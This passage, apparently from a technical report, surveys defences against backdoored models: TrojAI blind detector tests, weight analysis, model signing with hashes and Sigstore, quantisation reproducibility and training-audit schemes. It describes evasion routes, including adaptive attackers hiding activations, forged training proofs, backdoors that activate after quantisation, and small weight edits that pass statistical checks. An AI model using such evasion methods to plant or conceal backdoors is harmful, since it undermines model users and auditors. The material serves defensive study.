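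The method gave a clear signal for all eight backdoored models in the study when the prompts contained the trigger. It is less useful to a defender who doesn't have the trigger if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to such a string in meaning. Two of the models had a secret suffix that removed their safety restrictions. The method could not locate the suffix, but it ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that someone had altered how the models refuse. Some of the difference on these requests might be innocent, since any two chat models with separate safety training will differ on them.

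The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the team had added a few groups near the triggers by hand, and a large collection of ordinary prompts might contain fewer of them. The method only ranks groups, so one always comes first, even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether it means anything. Each scan requires fine-tuning a complete model. The choice of public model also matters. When the team used Llama to imitate Qwen, the method still ranked relevant groups better than chance, but much worse than with a model from the same family.

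The two approaches can complement each other. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their score to the 512 samples, the question about *Goblet of Fire* ranked second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and an arithmetic statement. A defender could therefore have a model generate many prompts and use the score to select the few worth reading.

The team also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. This made the backdoor hard to learn. Without this training, the Harry Potter trigger worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. At the weakest setting of this training, the trigger worked 43% or 48% of the time, depending on which prompts the attacker used, and the group fell to 9th or 31st place. At the strongest setting, in one version, the trigger worked only 13% of the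 time and the group fell to 86th.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without giving up the backdoor, though they describe the test as preliminary because it covers only one backdoor. The intermediate results are less reassuring. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranking groups would have missed the group ranked 31st, and a backdoor that works about half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

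## How trigger detectors did in blind tests

Most results for trigger detectors come from teams that tested their own methods on backdoors they had chosen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 and paid several research teams to build detectors. A separate test team made the models and tested the detectors on ones that the detector teams had never seen, with NIST running the evaluations.

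### How the rounds worked

The test team made 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds added text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, agents that navigate simple games, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

In most rounds, the test team published some of the models for practice and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Research teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran without a network connection. Because a team could submit again after about 12 hours, it could in principle tune a detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST could check for this with the holdout set.

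Blind test results are stronger evidence than a developer's own tests. Developers couldn't pick attacks that suited their method or examine a puzzling model by hand, and the public leaderboard listed their failures along with their successes.

The backdoors also became harder to find. The first triggers were coloured polygons on invented traffic signs. Later ones worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some were Instagram filters that changed the whole image. The test team also published fewer practice models, and in some rounds it published only one clean model and one backdoored model.

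The TrojAI test team planted its backdoors mostly with ordinary poisoning and did not optimise them to evade the submitted detectors. It came closest to doing so in a round on Android malware, for which it first tried existing detection methods on several attacks. The best method scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one attack, where guessing would score 0.5. An adaptive attacker would go further and train the backdoor against a particular detector, so TrojAI's scores are probably optimistic for a defender whose opponent knows the detector. NIST also warns that the leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset in question and do not indicate a detector's general quality. A separate competition, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, had a track for evasive backdoors.

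### Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC

For each model, a detector returns a probability *p* that the model has a backdoor. TrojAI first scored these answers by cross-entropy, the average over all models of

- −log *p* for a backdoored model
- −log(1 − *p*) for a clean model

Detectors were scored by cross-entropy, where lower is better. A detector that always gives a 0.5 probability that the model is backdoored scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If the model is clean, a probability of 0.9 scores 2.3 and a probability of 0.999 scores 6.9.

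Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. In a malware round, one submission gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92, and had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147. Another submission separated backdoored models from clean ones better but had a cross-entropy of 0.244.

The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank the models. The second submission scored higher on this measure, 0.992 to 0.958. A detector can have a high ROC-AUC without giving realistic probabilities, and a buyer can't tell from the ROC-AUC how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce.

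### Scores by domain

Reese and colleagues list trigger inversion results from 17 rounds for three groups, based at Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI. The table gives the range of ROC-AUC for each group. A dash means Reese and colleagues list no result.

| Domain | Rounds | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.86–0.93 |
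| Text classification and similar tasks | 5 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.85 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | – | – |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android malware | 1 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | 1 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Indiana's score of 0.61 came from the image round of February 2021. SRI reached 0.93 and Purdue 0.90 in the same round, so the backdoors were evidently detectable and Indiana's low score reflects its method. In the August 2020 round, Indiana's detector had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, so it must have assigned high probabilities to the wrong answer for many models.

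The list makes trigger inversion look better than it was overall, because it covers only the rounds in which the approach gave acceptable results, which were more than half of the total. It leaves out the last language-model round, where every detector did badly.

The perfect scores also come from methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For the game-playing agents, SRI measured how small changes in what an agent observes affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. An agent with a backdoor may, for instance, see nothing wrong with walking into lava. For language models, Purdue used BAIT, which searches for the target. SRI looked for text the model had memorised, by splitting a sequence into a beginning *x* and an ending *y* and calculating

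*MS*(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*, *y*) · log [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) · P(*y*))]

The score is high if the two parts occur together much more often than by chance, as the parts of a planted sentence do. The teams did reconstruct triggers for images, ordinary text tasks and object detection, and the best scores there were mostly between 0.9 and 0.96. A detector that scores 0.9 rates a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one in about a tenth of pairs.

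### Weight analysis

TrojAI's other main approach, weight analysis, examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. A team calculates statistics of the weights in each layer, such as their mean, largest value and the singular values of the weight matrix. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics, using models already labeled as clean or backdoored.

A backdoor can leave traces in the weights because the network has to assign the target label to images of every class once they carry the trigger. In many networks, the final-layer weights for that label therefore add up to an unusually large number. One team only tested whether any label's sum was an outlier.

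Weight analysis is fast. A detector from the research institute ICSI took about ten minutes to check all the models in a round on PDF malware. The next table compares the best scores Reese and colleagues give for each approach, though the weight analysis figures may not all come from the hidden test sets.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
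| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Weight analysis did as well or better in four of the five rounds. It fell behind in the second object-detection round, which used more varied datasets and architectures than the first. A classifier trained on a few types of model has trouble when there are more types.

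ICSI's detector also became less accurate as the models grew, even with the dataset and trigger held constant. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor without any of them standing out. A larger network also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, which may explain part of the decline.

Neuron order causes another problem. Two networks trained from different random starting points may do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so comparing their weights position by position is meaningless. One team sorted the weights in each layer, which raised ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign models trained from scratch. But sorting threw away useful information in models fine-tuned from a common original, whose neurons already match, and the score fell from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture.

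Weight analysis requires a good collection of similar models, and it produces a probability instead of a trigger that a defender can test. Reese and colleagues suggest using it to screen models quickly and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

### The cost of scanning an object detector

An image classifier gives one label per image, while an object detector proposes many boxes, most of which it never displays, and labels each one. A backdoor may change the label of just one object, and the defender doesn't know which box to watch or where the trigger goes. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, averaged about 50 hours per model, well over TrojAI's ten-minute limit.

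The Purdue group's method, ODSCAN, met the limit by narrowing the search in stages:

1. Using a few clean images, pick the pairs of original and target class that look most likely to be part of an attack.
2. Place a trial trigger near an object of the original class, and adjust it for a few steps to push all the boxes towards the target class.
3. Keep the boxes that respond most strongly, continue with those, and repeat the selection.
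4. Check how often the finished trigger works and how confident the model is in the changed boxes.

ODSCAN also restricts the trigger to an adjustable polygon. This rules out faint patterns over the whole picture, which an attacker could hardly apply to a real scene. It needs the final check because some patches fool clean object detectors more than half the time, and the triggers it reconstructs for real backdoors may work only 50% to 70% of the time.

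ODSCAN came first in the February 2023 round with a score of 0.926. In the August 2022 round it came second with 0.951, just behind a customised version from the same group. A scan took a few hundred seconds.

Its success depended on the kind of backdoor. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested it on attacks that operate at the level of the whole scene and found an accuracy of 50% in every configuration. On 360 further models with other attacks and architectures, its mean ROC-AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.87 for the paper's own method, DistScan. These tests were again run by the developer of a rival method, but unfavourable settings alone are unlikely to explain a constant 50%.

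### Overfitting, settings and weak backdoors

The test team ran detectors from the February 2021 image round on the published, test and holdout models (IARPA, 2024). Several did better on the published models than on the hidden test and holdout models, so they had partly memorised their training examples. But they did about equally well on the two hidden sets, which suggests that teams had not tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions.

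Transferring detectors to other sets of models was a bigger problem. The test team ran detectors from three successive image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. SRI's detector for February 2021 did well on that round but poorly on the two before it. Some of Purdue's detectors for the same round also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably on the December 2020 models, but Purdue had already worked on both earlier rounds. Moving a method to another domain, such as text, took the teams substantial new work.

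Some detectors did hold up within a domain. SRI's method for game-playing agents reached 0.98 in a new environment without tuning, and BAIT kept its perfect score when the test team revised the language-model round.

A detector's own settings can also change its results. The test team took a highly ranked ICSI detector, tried 128 values for each of several training settings, and ran every retrained version on 119 models. About 10% of the results were wrong when the team varied the learning rate, compared with 1% when it varied the minimum number of examples in each branch of the detector's decision trees. The learning rates that led to right and wrong results overlapped considerably, so no range was clearly safe.

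In the February 2021 round, backdoors that worked less reliably were harder to find. A 2024 round with game-playing agents showed no clear difference. The detectors were right about 89% of the time when the attack success rate was lower and 85% when it was higher, which is within the margin of error. These comparisons are rough. The settings in the 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and the test team had results for about 300.

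The rounds contained few very weak backdoors. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), a release of leftover models, includes some that the test team had excluded because their accuracy or attack success rate was too low. An attacker might be satisfied with a backdoor that fell short of the team's minimums.

### Why language models remain unsolved

The perfect scores for language models come from a round in April 2024 with 12 hidden models. If half of them had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so the two teams were not just lucky. But the backdoors were easy to find, because each trigger was a fixed phrase that led to a fixed response, and the models had learned these phrases so thoroughly that they would complete them. Given the word "mercury", one model continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

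The test team then developed backdoors that changed the meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. In one example, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. It could write advertisements that were not in its training data, so a method like BAIT had no fixed text to find.

The next language-model round, in October 2024, had 136 hidden models. The submitted detectors all scored below 0.6, with cross-entropies above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Because of these results, Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved problem, even though they also report perfect scores. They expect further difficulty from triggers that are abstract ideas or depend on the course of a conversation.

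### When backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. That share is sensible for comparing detectors but very different from the share in a public model library. Suppose a detector catches 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's scanner did for fixed outputs, and flags 1% of clean ones. The table shows the results it would give on 10,000 models in each case.

| | Half have backdoors | Ten have backdoors |
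|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 4,400 | about 9 |
| Clean models flagged | 50 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 8% |

In the second case, only about 9 of 109 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below one in a thousand. TrojAI's rounds were too small to measure such a rate. The February 2021 test set had 288 models, about 144 of them clean, and even a detector that flagged none of the clean models could have an actual false-alarm rate of around 2%.

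Running a second detector on the 109 flagged models would help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about eight real alarms and one false one would remain. But two trigger detectors are unlikely to make independent errors, because a clean model with a natural trigger can cause a false alarm in both.

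## What a chain of checksums can prove about a model

A defender who compares a model's files with recorded hashes learns whether the files have changed since someone made the record. This check ignores the model's behaviour, so a natural trigger can't cause a false alarm. The result is far more certain than a trigger detector's score, but it doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

### Checksums, hashes, signatures and provenance records

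An error-detecting checksum, such as the CRC-32 value in a ZIP archive, catches accidental damage because losing a few bits during a download will almost certainly change the checksum. It does not stop an attacker, who can alter a model and then adjust four other bytes to restore the original value.

A cryptographic hash makes this infeasible. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain that such a function must make it hard to find two inputs with the same hash, and hard to find an input that produces a given hash. If a file matches a genuine recorded hash, it is the recorded file.

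A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker who replaces both a model and the hash published next to it still can't produce the original signer's signature.

A provenance record describes where a file came from. *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software supply chains, uses "attestation" to mean an authenticated statement about a piece of software. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim names the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give the model's score on a benchmark. A signature shows who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true.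 A customer who finds that a claim is false can stop trusting its signer.

No single standard defines the term "checksum chain". CoSAI recommends "signature chaining", which links a model to the models and data it came from. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) links the record of each training step to the one before. Sharif's draft proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, describes a chain that runs from the training data to each output. A buyer offered a model with a "chain" therefore needs to ask where the chain begins and ends.

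### Building a chain

Write *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end. For a training run that saves three checkpoints (copies of the weights at different stages), a developer could build the chain like this:

1. Hash every training file, then hash the ordered list of those hashes to get *c*₀.
2. Add the code and the settings, including the random seed and the starting weights: *c*₁ = *H*(*c*₀ ‖ *H*(code) ‖ *H*(settings)).
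3. Add each checkpoint as training produces it: *c*₂ = *H*(*c*₁ ‖ *H*(checkpoint 1)), and so on up to *c*₄.
4. Add the released files: *c*₅ = *H*(*c*₄ ‖ *H*(released files)).

Suppose someone later changes one weight in the second checkpoint, and a defender recomputes the chain.

| Link | What it adds | Recomputed value |
|---|---|---|
| *c*₀ | Training data | Same |
| *c*₁ | Code and settings | Same |
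| *c*₂ | Checkpoint 1 | Same |
| *c*₃ | Checkpoint 2 | Different |
| *c*₄ | Checkpoint 3 | Different |
| *c*₅ | Released files | Different |

The third checkpoint and the released files are untouched, but their links change because each link includes the one before it. The first link that differs shows where the change is but not how large it is, since altering a single bit of the input flips about half the bits of the hash.

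An attacker who can edit the checkpoint can probably edit the list of links too. Recomputing *c*₃ to *c*₅ takes little time, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. The defender can detect the change only by comparing the new *c*₅ with a copy of the original that the attacker could not rewrite. Because *c*₅ depends on everything before it, the developer has to protect only these 32 bytes, by signing them, publishing them or leaving them with another organisation. If the developer does this only at the end, an insider can rewrite the chain at any time before then, so signing each link as it is created is safer.

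A plain list of hashes is awkward for a large dataset. A Merkle tree hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To prove that a document belongs to the dataset, the developer only has to supply the neighbouring hashes along the path from the document to the root, which is about 30 hashes for a billion documents.

Hashing a model takes little time compared with training it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, timed it on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing the 30 gigabytes of files for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took about one second. Hashing the 2.3 terabytes for the 405-billion-parameter version, far more than the server could hold in memory, took 32 minutes. Signing added less than a second.

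### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its central part, a manifest that lists every file in the model with its hash. The manifest can include the weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and one signature covers all of it. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

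A publisher can sign with a long-lived private key, but anyone who steals that key can sign malicious models with it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by using a new key each time. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The publisher creates a temporary pair of keys and logs in with an existing account, for instance at Google or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to this identity. The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes.
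3. The publisher signs the manifest's hash and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that only allows additions.
4. Rekor returns a Merkle proof that the entry is in the log, and the publisher releases this proof with the model. Nobody needs the private key any more.

To verify the model, a user tells the software which identity to expect. The software checks the certificate, the signature and the log proof, recomputes the hash of each file, and accepts the model only if everything matches. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that this works even after the certificate has expired. The user has to know the right identity, because an attacker can also open a Google account and produce a valid signature for a backdoored model.

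The log makes misuse of a stolen login visible, but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who signs as the publisher leaves a public entry, which the publisher can find by monitoring the log. The log also lets users confirm that nobody sent one of them a different version from the rest.

Publishers have adopted signing unevenly. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's model hub, Kaggle, that signs models automatically during upload. On Hugging Face, fewer than 2% of models used an older feature for signing changes, according to studies from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite.

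Signature checking lags behind signing. In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* described serving-side verification as still manual. Red Hat distributes an add-on that makes a computing cluster verify a model before starting it, but administrators must mark the workloads it applies to. Many signed models presumably run without anyone checking their signatures.

### Weights swapped after signing

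If a developer signs a clean model and an attacker then replaces its weights on the hub, in transit or on the user's disk, the hash no longer matches and verification fails, however small the change or well hidden the backdoor. This check catches the horizontal-class and GRASP backdoors, which Neural Cleanse could rarely or never detect, as easily as a backdoor triggered by a white square in the corner of an image.

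This protection covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on systems whose operators sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files around them. Signing the whole bundle, and checking it when the model runs, prevents the attack. Backdoors in a chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model, leave the weights untouched, and the same steps prevent them.

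### Data poisoned before the first hash

A hash identifies a file regardless of what the file contains. If the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments are in the dataset when the developer computes *c*₀, the chain will record them like any other data, and every later link and the signature on the finished model will match. The planted text in the DeepSeek R1 case that Banerjee and Aarne describe would also have passed these checks.

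A hash recorded before an attack would catch some poisoning, such as when an attacker buys an expired domain from an image dataset's list of links and replaces its images. If the dataset's creators recorded a hash of each image when they made the list, a developer who downloads the images years later can reject any that have changed. The hashes can't help with a page that was already malicious when a crawler first visited it.

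### A dishonest or compromised signer

A backdoored model can carry a valid signature, whether the signer knows about the backdoor or a colleague altered the weights before an honest signer signed them. Insider tampering is a realistic risk, since ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of its models.

The earlier a model is signed, the less time an insider has to alter it unnoticed. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so users can detect changes made after signing but not those made between the end of training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training has produced it and again at publication. An insider would then have to tamper with the model during training or also compromise the signing system.

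Attackers can also use stolen accounts to upload models under other people's names. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention a search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have allowed this. Signing models with an identity separate from the hub account would stop such an upload from passing as genuine. Meiklejohn and colleagues also suggest that a hub could confirm publishers' identities to Sigstore, which would make signing easier but could let someone who takes over a hub account sign as well.

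### An innocent quantisation that nobody recorded

The check can also reject a harmless model. Many users run a quantised version, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party often makes this version. Its hash can't match the original developer's manifest, and the user can't tell from the mismatch whether anyone has tampered with the model.

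CoSAI proposes that whoever quantises the model should sign the result. Liu and Tsai (2026) object in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this only shows who made the file. A dishonest quantiser could insert a backdoor and sign that version. To show that the quantised file comes from the signed original, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get the same bytes.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offer models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. For 148 of them, the original weights and calibration data were obtainable, but the record of the software build was missing.

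They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories. They succeeded with one using only the published information. After they worked out a compiler setting and the exact format of each part of the model, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an Intel-type processor. The compiler setting determines whether the processor calculates *a* · *b* + *c* with one rounding or two. This difference can change the scale the program sets for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. In a separate test, turning off the single-rounding operation made all four formats come out identical on two types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

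Accepting files that only approximately match the expected result would be risky. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could make about 2 million small changes in a model with 1.5 billion parameters without exceeding the differences between honest builds. In one test, they slightly changed only the weights linked to a particular word. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical checks did not detect the changes.

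Reproducing a quantised file exactly does not rule out a backdoor. A publisher can prepare the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantisation, much as some backdoors become active only after fine-tuning. Someone who quantised those weights honestly would then produce the backdoored file, and everyone who repeated the work would get the same one.

### Weights altered in memory

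A file check cannot detect changes to the weights after the program has loaded them. Bit-flip attacks change a few chosen bits of a model, typically by exploiting faults in memory hardware, and can leave the file on disk unchanged. CoSAI therefore recommends verifying a model as close as possible to its use, such as just before loading it.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the check to the graphics processor. Ordinary hashing works through a file in order, which suits a graphics processor badly, and hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters can take up to 26 seconds on a conventional processor. Sentry hashes many blocks at once and combines the results. One of its methods, lattice hashing, hashes each block together with its position and adds up the results:

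total = Σ *h*(position, block) mod *q*

The order of addition doesn't matter, so the defender can process thousands of blocks in parallel. If one block legitimately changes, the defender subtracts its old hash and adds the new one. Sentry verified models up to 269 times faster than the conventional method it was compared with. It can also compute a hash for each layer, so after fine-tuning a defender can confirm that the layers meant to stay fixed haven't changed.

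Sentry protects against tampering before the weights reach the graphics processor's memory, but not afterwards. To detect later tampering, an operator could recompute the hash while the model is running, but an attacker could still change the weights and restore them between two checks, or falsify the result if they controlled the machine. If the server converts the weights to another format while loading them, the operator needs a recorded hash of the converted version.

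*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that in modern deployments an operator may combine several models, adapters and prompt templates at run time, so no single file hash describes the system that answers the user. A customer who reaches the model only through an API can't compute any of these hashes and has to judge the model by its answers, which is the purpose of canary inputs.

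### Checking the steps between hashes

A chain shows which checkpoints the developer recorded and in what order, but it does not show that training on the listed data turned one checkpoint into the next. A dishonest developer could train on extra poisoned examples, then record the resulting checkpoint after the hash of a clean dataset. The chain would still be valid, even though the clean dataset alone did not produce that checkpoint.

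*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed checking this by repeating parts of the training. The trainer keeps the checkpoints, the settings and the order of the data. The verifier confirms that the starting weights came from the required random distribution, picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, and trains again from the start of each. If *W* is the recorded checkpoint at the end of an interval and *W*′ the verifier's own result, the interval passes if

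‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. To save effort, the verifier concentrates on the intervals with the largest changes in the weights.

The tolerance is necessary because two honest runs rarely give identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of processor split them differently. The differences accumulate over many training steps, so the final weights and their hashes won't match.

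Any tolerance also lets a dishonest trainer make changes smaller than ε without being detected. This is a serious weakness against backdoors, which may alter the weights only slightly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) add that a handful of poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, so a verifier who repeats only part of the training can miss them.

*Proof-of-Learning* also had a different aim: to show that someone had done the work of training a model. Its definition of a dishonest forgery covers only strategies that take less computation than honest training, so it excludes an attacker who does a full training run on poisoned data.

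Researchers soon found ways to forge even the original kind of proof, beginning with *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes a forgery that requires the finished weights and the training data. The forger trains honestly for a short time, then alters training examples so that a single step appears to lead from there to the finished model.

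Another type of forgery presents a different sequence of data that ends at the same weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that a model then appears both to have and not to have learned from the same examples. In principle, a trainer could use this to show a clean history for a model trained on poisoned data.

### How many steps to repeat

Xia and colleagues make forgery after the fact much harder by requiring the trainer to seal the chain before learning which steps the auditor will check. The auditor then draws steps at random. If *k* of *N* steps are dishonest and the auditor checks *s* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

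*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. For a run of 200 steps, this gives the following results.

| Dishonest steps | Chance of finding one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 180 |
| 5 | 23% | 74 |
| 10 | 41% | 41 |

Sampling works well against a trainer who cheats throughout to save money, but poorly against one who hides a backdoor in a few steps. The odds of catching the backdoor may be somewhat better in practice, because the auditor has to start from the last saved checkpoint and so also repeats some earlier steps.

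Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by checking steps more often if they looked unusual, judging by changes in the loss and the size of each update. In runs on a model with 7 billion parameters, the steps ranked as most unusual included 9 of 15 with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 in which the trainer had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When the ranking missed skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling. It is unclear where a poisoned step would rank, and an attacker could try to make it look ordinary.

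*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes repeating only the most suspicious training segments, because repeating all of them would take too much computation. It applies tests that need less computation to every segment, such as looking for jumps in the loss.

### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, designed a check aimed specifically at backdoors in language models. In Proof-of-Training-Steps, the auditor works alongside the trainer instead of waiting for the finished model:

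1. Both start from the same weights.
2. The trainer performs one training step and reports the new weights, the data and the settings.
3. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer, which converts the model's internal features into predictions for the next token.
4. The auditor compares the two versions of that layer and rejects the step if the distance between them exceeds a threshold.

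For a single training step, the auditor can update only the last layer without affecting the comparison. Training computes all the updates from the weights at the start of the step, so the last layer changes in the same way whether or not the earlier layers change. This saves the auditor the time of calculating the other updates. It doesn't work over several steps, because the trainer's earlier layers will have changed and the auditor's will not.

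Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer mixed in examples that taught the model to refuse harmless requests after a trigger, or to comply with harmful ones, but reported using only clean data. In three of the models, the last layer deviated noticeably when about 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned. Verification was up to three times faster than training, so checking every step would add at least a third to the computation.

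The exception was Llama 3.2, where the deviation appeared only when 50% of the examples were poisoned. It was also the model where the refusal backdoor worked best at low poisoning rates. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the trigger succeeded 56% of the time on average, although results varied widely between runs. Comparing a few more layers made the attack detectable earlier. A trainer who secretly ran extra poisoned steps was easier to catch, because three hidden steps more than tripled the distance.

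A poisoning rate of 10% is high. When Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, most batches would have contained none of the 250 poisoned documents. The auditor also sets the threshold from the spread of distances in honest runs. If the threshold allowed 99% of honest steps to pass, an honest run of 10,000 steps would produce about 100 false alarms.

The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer. The method also doesn't suit LoRA, which usually leaves the last layer unchanged. Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to pretraining.

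### Repeating training exactly

If every honest run gave identical weights, the verifier could compare hashes without having to allow for small differences. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that this mode guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform. An auditor with a different graphics card could still get different weights.

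*Verde* (2025) solves this by fixing the order of calculations on all hardware. If two parties disagree about a result, *Verde*'s procedure narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation, which a referee can quickly recalculate. The total computation stays below ten times that of ordinary training.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, used the same approach to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Besides the order of additions, they had to fix how processors round combined operations, treat numbers very close to zero and generate random numbers. They also had to keep the training data in the same order however many processors took part. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and the whole run ends in a single hash.

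Anyone can repeat a step of this run on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Repeating the whole run on one such computer is infeasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. How convincing the final hash is depends on the share of steps that independent people have repeated.

Larger developers may be able to do something similar. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. A training run can therefore be repeated exactly on matching equipment, though not necessarily on an outsider's equipment.

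Cryptographic proofs could in theory remove the need to repeat training and keep the weights and data secret, but proving a complete training run takes a great deal of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of that computation by proving only how the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a proof takes 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. Like any test on chosen inputs, this one misses a backdoor if none of the text contains the trigger.

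### Why honest training can still produce a backdoor

Suppose an auditor repeats every step and every bit agrees. This establishes that

*W* = Train(*D*, code, settings)

where *W* is the finished model and *D* the recorded data. If *D* contains poisoned documents, the backdoor is part of the correct result, and each honest repetition will reproduce it. The trainer in *BadNets* needs no unusual training step, because ordinary training is what teaches the network to associate the trigger with the target.

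Xia and colleagues therefore state that their audit cannot detect harmful data that the trainer has openly recorded. Proof-of-Training-Steps has the same limit. It exposes a trainer who used different data from what they reported, but if the reported batch contains the poison, the auditor trains on it too and gets the same weights.

Verifying the training shows that the recorded data is complete. If someone later discovers a poisoned document, the developer can look up which models were trained on it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment that would let a developer prove whether a particular document was in the training set without revealing the others. This proof covers only the recorded list, so it is much stronger if someone has also verified that the trainer used exactly that list. The investigator still has to recognise the poison, which is hard when it looks like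 an ordinary note about a software fix.

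## Canary inputs as a test for changed or backdoored models

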